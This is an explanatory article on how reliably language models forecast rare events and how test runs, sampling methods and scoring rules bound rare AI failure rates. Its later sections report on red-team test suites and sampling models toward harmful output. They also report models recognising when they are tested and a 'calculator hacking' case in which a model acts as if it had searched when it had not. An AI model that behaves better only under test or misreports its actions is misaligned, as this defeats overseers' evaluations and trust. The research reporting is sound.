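Researchers use "confidence" to mean the probability that a model states for an event ("3%" or "very unlikely"), the likelihood it assigns to a piece of text, or its estimate of the chance that its own answer is right.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the sentence's text likelihood. This reflects what people tend to write, which can differ a lot from what tends to happen. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues gave language models pairs of sentences, one describing an unlikely event and the other an impossible one. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". When only the impossible sentence used a word related to its subject, as "brake" is to "car", every model rated the impossible sentence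 more likely at least half the time.

A model's confidence in its answer is closer to what a forecaster of rare events needs, which is the probability the model states for the event itself. If a model answers "no" to "Will this happen?" with 95% confidence, its probability for the event is 5%. But a researcher can make this conversion only if they know which answer the 95% refers to.

Models should state probabilities as figures, because words are too coarse. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions of probability into whole numbers from 0 to 100. Most models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher numbers than people do, and they put "possible" at about 51, compared with 37 for people. A bigger problem for estimates of catastrophe is that the list has nothing between "impossible" and "very unlikely".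 A model limited to those words, or to whole percentages, can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from Kalshi's contracts. Five models forecast 300 events with outcomes in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel gave them each question and its rules, but no news or prices. Since 40% of the events happened, always forecasting 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.240. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, at 0.227, and the other four did worse.

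Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%. Its average forecast was 5.4%, but seven of the events (19.4%) happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been about 0.3%. The forecasts were almost certainly too low, although with only 36 events the true rate could be from about 8% to 36%.

This is very close to the record of Tetlock's political experts. Going from 40% to 19.4% cuts the odds to 36% of their starting value, compared with 35% for outcomes that the experts ruled out. If the forecast of 5.4% had been correct, the odds would have fallen to about 9% of their starting value. As with the experts, the 19.4% depends on the mix of questions.

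Nel's results for some of the other models have a flaw. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". But it also said that a model that was 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like confidence in whichever answer the model gave. GPT-5.2 seems to have interpreted the instruction that way, because it answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%.

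| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Figures below 10% | Share of those events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 36 | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 73 | 36% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 38 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 10 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Nel calculates the calibration scores as if every percentage a model states were its probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's percentages averaged 80%, while 40% of the events happened, and that difference accounts for nearly all of its calibration error of 39.5 percentage points, the worst of the five models. If the percentages instead describe its confidence in its answers, they should be compared with the 65% of its answers that were correct, which would make GPT-5.2 overconfident by 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3.

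Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but this conclusion depends largely on GPT-5.2's score. In early 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of forecasting bots. The two bots in each pair used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the one with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs.

The flaw matters less for figures below 10%, since a model is unlikely to choose an answer and then say that it is 5% sure of it. Qwen3's low figures were nearly useless, because the events it put below 10% happened almost as often as the average event. Nel also counted how often the models were wrong when they were over 90% sure of an answer, which avoids the flaw. The error rates ranged from 15% for DeepSeek to 32% for Qwen3, with Claude at 21%, although the models had implied that the chance of error was below 10%.

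If a model answers "no" to a question about extinction and adds "97%", meaning its confidence in that answer, a program that collects the numbers may record a 97% chance of extinction instead of 3%. To avoid this, researchers can ask for the probability that extinction happens instead of a yes-or-no answer with a confidence level. They can then ask separately for the probability that it doesn't happen and check that the two add up to 100%.

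In a larger test, newer models were not clearly better. Li, Li and Cong's *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gave 3,000 Polymarket questions to four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models, again without news or prices. On events after the models' training data ended, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always giving the overall frequency. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. The paper doesn't report calibration for low forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether Claude is still overconfident near zero.

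### Hard questions and easy ones

Models seemed to make the opposite error in a test where the correct probabilities were known. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from US life tables.

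The models' average stated probability that a guess was within one year of the correct answer was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of guesses were that close. For being within 20 years, the average stated probability was 80.5%, and 92.0% of guesses were. The models were thus overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Across five other sets of questions, the models were overconfident about logic puzzles and mostly underconfident about science trivia and reading comprehension.

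Models overstated a chance of about 10% in this test, but in KalshiBench the events they put below 10% happened more often than they predicted. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that random error can produce both results in people's estimates. It can do the same here because Michael and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard the task was, while Nel grouped them by the probability the model stated. If a model's estimates of AI risk are noisy, its average answer to many versions of a question may be too high, even though its lowest answers are too low.

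The hard-easy effect was much weaker in models trained to reason before answering. Their stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the correct ones, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3, an older model without such training, gave nearly the same confidence however hard the task was.

Most models also rounded their probabilities. About 91% of the figures from the models without reasoning training were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from the reasoning models. A model that rounded the probability of a rare event this way would have to give either 0% or 5%.

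### Growth that may break

A model can score well overall and still misjudge the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026) studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as cases in an epidemic. They found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts because those models put too much probability on very high values.

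Their main test used a computer strategy game. The researchers paused games between AI players, described the situation to 28 language models, and asked them to forecast quantities such as each civilisation's treasury, population and territory. For each quantity, a model gave the values that it thought the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The researchers scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They correlated these scores with an index of each model's general ability. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better.

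| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then fall | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with the same kind of fall | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Same, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 |

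The estimate of −0.42 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The forecasts for the four quantities that often fell during a game show that the error arose because the more capable models detected the growth but extended it too far. Their 90% values were better than the other models' at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest, while their 10% values changed little.

In the straight-line test, more capable models did better even though growth ended just as abruptly, so a collapse alone doesn't cause the problem. The error from extending a straight line too far is limited, but with exponential growth it soon becomes enormous.

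Merrill and colleagues tested influenza to find out whether the effect was specific to disease data, and they found no significant correlation. This fits their explanation, because even the fastest-growing flu epidemics in their data grew much less sharply than the worst measles outbreaks. But with only 27 models, a mildly negative correlation is still possible.

The measles result is the best evidence from real data, because the researchers used every suitable season before the vaccine. They also found negative correlations for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had picked those cases knowing that the growth had ended. Telling the models what the numbers measured removed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s might end with a currency reform, but its middle estimate was still about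 seven million times too high.

An ordinary Brier score did not detect any of this. Suppose two models forecast an epidemic, and both give a 90% chance of 100 cases. One puts the remaining 10% on 1,000 cases, and the other puts it on 100,000. Both therefore give a 10% chance of more than 500 cases. If there are 100 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, but the score for the whole distribution is 9 for the first model and 999 for the second. In the strategy game, the correlation was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same games. It was +0.50 when Merrill and colleagues converted each of the models' distributions into a probability at a single threshold, even though the same forecasts had looked worse on the full score.

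Many forecasts about AI start from something that is growing ever faster, such as spending, test scores or losses from AI-assisted crime. If a capable model extends such a trend to estimate the chance of a disaster that costs trillions of dollars, this study suggests its answer may be too high. But the study tested values with a 10% chance of being exceeded, so it is weak evidence about probabilities of 0.1%. And when growth continued, the more capable models' high values were closer to the truth.

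### Models and superforecasters

The models in these tests had no access to news. AI systems that use search tools and combine several models now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

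Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is unfair. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from one round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so comparing their scores with the human ones requires a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and said it would run a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

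Good Judgment also asks whether the systems are copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows to participants. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. About three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard failed to beat even the price that entrants had been shown, which was ten days older. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the newer price, and neither result remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 527 entries.

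A contest on Metaculus avoids both objections, because people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. In the latest round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The score is 100 times the logarithm of the professionals' probability for what happened divided by the bots', so the professionals' probabilities were on average about 0.3% higher, for example 70.2% rather than 70%. That difference is far from significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind.

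### Too few questions below 1%

Forecasters with the same average score can still differ in how well they judge probabilities near zero. No benchmark described here has enough questions to test forecasts well below 1%. KalshiBench's lowest group covers all forecasts from 0% to 10%, and in spring 2026 Metaculus gave only 63 yes-or-no questions to both people and bots.

Among tests on real events, ForecastBench comes closest to testing very small probabilities. By August 2026, about 3,000 of its market questions had outcomes, and about half of those had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. At best, if all 1,500 of those events were very unlikely, there would be enough to check forecasts of 1%, but only about half the 2,995 cases without an occurrence needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Many of the questions are also related, which reduces the evidence further. The superforecasters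 had only 57 market questions with outcomes, so their very low and very high forecasts are even less well tested than the models'.

Dominus found that the average entry did better against the market price when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. This could mean many systems estimate extreme probabilities worse than traders do, although the analysis doesn't show whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

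Simulations only partly solve this problem. Lee and colleagues' ForecastBench-Sim uses 1,000 replays. If an event never happens in them, a model's estimate of 5% is too high, but 1,000 replays are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

### Asking models about AI catastrophe

The known errors include both underestimates and overestimates, so there is no standard correction for a model's estimate of AI catastrophe. KalshiBench suggests that a single very low figure is probably too low. The tests with life tables and growing series suggest that an average of many answers, or an extrapolation from a rising curve, may be too high.

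A model may also be repeating a number it has read. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price. For AI catastrophe, the numbers a model could copy include the 14% on Manifold and the 5% from a survey of AI researchers, and nobody can check the accuracy of either. If a model also answers 5%, that adds little support for the survey's figure, because the model may have copied it.

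Asking several models helps less than it seems. Li and colleagues measured how closely the six models' squared errors moved together from one question to the next. The average correlation was 0.42 for older events and 0.62 for events after the training data ended, with most of the rise among the Claude models. If the errors of n models have a correlation of ρ, averaging the models is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

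n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.62, the result is about 1.5. This is only a rough guide, because a surprising outcome raises the squared errors of all forecasters together, even those who made no mistake. The squared errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1. Models from different companies may also differ more than versions of Claude do.

For AI catastrophe, though, there is good reason to expect shared errors, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same arguments about AI risk. If that text omits a way that a catastrophe could happen, or discusses at length one that is nearly impossible, ten models may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would mainly reflect their shared training text.

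Language models are probably more useful for the parts of a risk model that people can check within months, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a hacking test, or how often a known kind of attack will succeed. The best systems have a good record on such questions but no record of telling a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

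## What test runs can show about rare model failures

Some of the numbers in a risk model can be measured instead of judged. A developer can run an AI system thousands of times and count how often it does something harmful. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred uses. For much rarer ones, testers need extra assumptions, which can make their estimates too high or too low.

### Clean test suites

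Before releasing a model, developers often send it a fixed set of harmful requests and check whether it refuses them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an upper bound on the failure rate of a model that refuses them all. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the zero-event formula given earlier puts the failure rate on prompts like these below 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

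That upper bound of 0.57% allows up to 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests, but a model that never fails would get the same test result. The true failure rate may therefore be far below 0.57%, but treating it as zero because the test found no failures could mean overlooking thousands of harmful answers per million requests.

The table uses the same formula to show how often a test would miss a real problem. StrongREJECT, another common set, has 313 prompts, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

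| True failure rate | Average failures in a million uses | Chance that 313 prompts show none | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely. After 520 prompts with no failures, the chance that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possibilities are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

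These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team favors the safe model about as strongly as 4,400 prompts without a failure favor a 0.05% failure rate over a 0.1% rate. If the team would instead break the safe model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that one. Few developers report the break rates needed to tell these cases apart.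 To measure the rate for unsafe models, they would have to run the attack on a model they know to be unsafe.

### Projecting from the worst queries

Testing each prompt once also misses failures because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on the StrongREJECT prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the prompts. When the researchers let it choose at random and ran each prompt 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

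Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and that probability contains more information than a single refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred in testing:

1. They estimate the probability of a bad output for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve showing how the highest value grows with the number of queries.
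3. They extend the curve to the number of queries they expect after release.

The curve comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the probability for the worst of n queries, the method assumes that a graph of ln(−ln p) against ln n is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in n then moves ln p toward zero by the same fraction. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are extrapolated from them.

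| Number of queries | Power of ten | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Someone who found the worst of 100,000 queries and tried it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting the harmful output. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test data. If the second row were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

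Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the risk from the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. The method overstated the risk more often than it understated it, with 34% of forecasts too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

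Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test on complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But the error also averaged 17 percentage points, so many of the probabilities can't have been tiny.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as testers sent before it. Jones and colleagues also projected to at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A popular model receives billions of queries, so a developer with 1,000 test queries would have to extend the curve at least a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

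### Making rare failures common

Estimating a probability of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes many millions of samples. Importance sampling needs fewer because it samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy gives it once in ten. The researcher counts each harmful answer from the copy as one-thousandth of a failure. If the answer appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

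Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. However, the ordinary sampling used for comparison had only 10,000 samples per query, so it can't confirm estimates far below 0.01%.

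They then used the method to test how much wording matters. Another AI model reworded each query in 25 ways without trying to get round the safeguards. Phi-4, one of the five models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question on spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous rewording, the estimate was 19%. A probability measured on the testers' own wording could therefore be far too low for queries worded by the public.

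Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to make an event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. To check their estimates, they used events whose probability they could work out separately, mostly whether a particular word or part of a word would appear in a short text. They tested 319 events on two small models.

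On the smaller model, with 128 samples after the retraining, about 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth. For events with probabilities of about one in 10 million to one in 100 million, the method needed less than one-800th of the computing that ordinary sampling would, even counting the retraining. For events that required three words, it reduced the computing by a factor of at most 35, and for fairly common events the retraining used more computing than it saved. A real failure, such as an agent deleting a company's records, is more like the three-word events because it takes several actions and can happen in many ways.

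*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples the activations themselves and estimates the probability that they fall in the regions that correspond to a rare event.

Importance sampling can badly understate a risk if the altered model never fails in one of the ways the original can. Suppose the original can fail in one way with a probability of one in a million and in another with a probability of one in a billion. If the altered model fails only in the second way, the estimate will usually be a thousand times too low, and the samples may still look consistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't rule this out. Both teams also needed access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

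### Failures nobody has seen yet

All these methods require testers to specify the failure in advance. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, instead estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If testers watch 1,000 sessions and 12 kinds of failure each appear in just one session, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%.

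To see why, we can move each of the 1,000 sessions in turn to the end of the list. A session moved there would show a new kind of failure only if no other session had that kind. If each session has at most one kind of failure, this is true of exactly 12 sessions.

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every session and stops once it looks low enough will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. The limit falls as new kinds of failure turn up less often.

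The researchers tested their upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure using about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model had identified the failures in these sessions, and the researchers had grouped them into 538 kinds. They drew sessions from this set at random, so they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure at every point. That chance started at about 15% and fell below 10%. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout the first 3,000 sessions. The target was 95%.

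It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million sessions, even if no failures appeared. The result also depends on the test sessions resembling real use, or differing from it in a known way, and on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds.

New failures can have a high expected cost even when they are unlikely. If an unseen failure has a one-in-10-million chance per session and would cost $1 trillion, it adds $100,000 to the expected cost of every session, yet a test of 5,000 sessions would almost certainly miss it. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that if the possible harm has no upper limit, no amount of sampling can put a limit on its expected cost.

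### Tests that look like tests

Finding no failures on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared the test prompts in AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to check this against.

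Models can also recognise tests and may behave better in them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running more tests it can recognise will produce more misleadingly clean results.

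Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from real conversations. They took exchanges between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On each of three measures of whether a model recognised that it was being tested, the rate in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

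The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live product, which they may be able to fix.

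Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates hardly changed. It gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI could discover its 21-fold error because it could soon measure the true rate in users' conversations. Rarer failures take longer to show up. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also can't show what a new model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked.

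### From failure rates to severe harm

Even an accurate failure rate for single attempts doesn't give the chance that an AI system will complete a dangerous task if it can keep trying. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a four-step task as part of a study of whether AI agents could spread by themselves. They started each model ten times at each step, and both models failed every time.

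Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts, each a try at one step, a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. With the ten clean runs per step, that number is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps its progress after a failure.

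Both figures assume that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the tests indicated. As with Carlsmith's steps, a shared cause would make that assumption false. If a single password gets the model through all four steps, and the model has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance of passing all four in a row is 1%. Multiplying the results of separate tests would give one in 100 million.

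A model can complete a dangerous task without causing a catastrophe. Suppose testers establish that a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus once in every million attempts to get them, and that people make 10,000 attempts a year. The chance of at least one usable answer in a year is then about 1%. Estimating the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people also requires judging whether the recipient could obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid being caught, and whether they would have succeeded without the model.

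If one expert puts the chance of all this at 10% and another at 0.01%, their estimates of the yearly risk are 0.1% and 0.0001%. More test runs wouldn't narrow that thousandfold gap, because the experts disagree about what people can do with the instructions.

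## What scoring rules can and cannot reward near zero

When test runs can't determine a probability, someone has to judge it, and paying for accuracy is one way to encourage careful judgement. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports that people overestimated rare events less when accurate estimates earned them money. But such payments depend on a score, and common scores give forecasters little reason to distinguish between tiny probabilities.

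### The cost of a tenfold error

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty for the error is (q − p)². If the true probability is 0.1%, the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081, for a forecast of 1% and 0.0009², or 0.00000081, for a forecast of 0.01%.

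Under the logarithmic score, the error costs p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For the same two forecasts:

- Saying 1% costs 0.001 × (−2.303) + 0.999 × 0.00905 = 0.0067.
- Saying 0.01% costs 0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.00090 = 0.0014.

| Stated probability when the truth is 0.1% | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
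| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001% | 0.00000098 | 0.0036 |
| 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |

The expected Brier score depends on how many percentage points a forecast is from the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, every lower forecast is within a tenth of a point of it, and even a forecast of 0% worsens the expected score by only 0.000001. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, ten thousand times as much.

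If the true probability p and the forecast q are both small, the error adds roughly p(r − 1 − ln r) to the expected penalty under the logarithmic score, where r is q/p. This penalty depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, but it is also proportional to p, so a tenfold error matters less as events get rarer. At a true probability of 0.01%, the same tenfold error adds about a tenth of the penalty it adds at 0.1%.

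Both rules penalise a tenfold overstatement more than a tenfold understatement. Suppose one of 1,000 such events happens, so that an accurate forecaster says 0.1% for each. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1% loses about 0.009 relative to the accurate one on each non-event, or 9.0 in total, and gains 2.3 on the event, for a net loss of 6.7. A forecaster who says 0.01% gains 0.9 in total on the non-events and loses 2.3 on the event, for a net loss of 1.4. Forecasters still get the best expected score by stating their true belief, so this asymmetry is no reason to lower an estimate.

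Besides honesty, a sponsor wants forecasters to work at forming better beliefs. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) compares how strongly different rules reward that work. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and a week's research would tell her which. Doing the research would improve her expected Brier score by 0.000025. Finding out whether some other event has a 40% or a 60% chance would improve it by 0.01, about 400 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the second improvement would be only about six times as large as the first.

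### Zeros and floors

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for tournaments on existential risk for this reason. They also note its drawback, which is that a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty and can never make up for it, as they could under the Brier score.

A platform can avoid infinite penalties by refusing forecasts below a floor, such as 1% or 0.1%. But a floor raises the recorded forecasts, much as Kalshi's one-cent minimum raised prices. If four people believe a risk is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, their average is 1.5% and their median is 0.55%. With a floor of 1%, the same beliefs produce an average of 2% and a median of 1%.

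The platform could instead record whatever people enter and apply the floor only when it calculates scores. The record would then include the low figures, but people would have no financial reason to choose carefully between 0.1% and 0.0001%.

### How luck affects a ranking

A better expected score reliably leads to a better actual score only over many questions. Suppose every question in a test concerns an independent event with a 0.1% chance. One forecaster always says 0.1%, a second always says 1%, and a third always says 0.01%. The table gives the chance that each inaccurate forecaster gets a better total logarithmic score than the accurate one.

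| Number of questions | "1%" beats "0.1%" | "0.01%" beats "0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 37% |
| 5,000 | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

If each event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the forecaster who is ten times too low is probably ahead of an accurate one after 100 questions, because most likely nothing has happened. The first event takes 1,000 questions on average, and until then the lowest forecast always scores best. Real events are often related, which makes the ranking even noisier.

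Most tests mix rare events with ordinary ones, and under the Brier score a single ordinary question can also outweigh a thousand rare ones. Over 1,000 of these rare events, the expected gap between the accurate forecaster and the one who says 0.01% is 0.0008 points. If an ordinary event happens after one of them gave it 70% and the other 60%, that question alone creates a gap of 0.07. Under the logarithmic score, the expected gap from the rare events is 1.4, and the gap from the ordinary one is 0.15.

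### Judging only the disasters

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court later convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and they were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the case as an example of the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging forecasts only when a disaster has occurred rewards people who always predict one.

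They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" took the same forecasts and added 2.5 standard deviations to each. Across all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

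The same thing happened with real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models. The one that did best over the whole period did worse than the simplest one when they counted only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. The problem is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as AI catastrophes.

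A milder version of the mistake is to give disasters extra weight. Suppose a sponsor multiplies a forecaster's penalty by w if the disaster happens. For a yes-or-no event, the report with the best expected score is no longer p but:

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If w is 10, someone who believes 1% should report 9.2%. As w grows, the best report approaches 100%.

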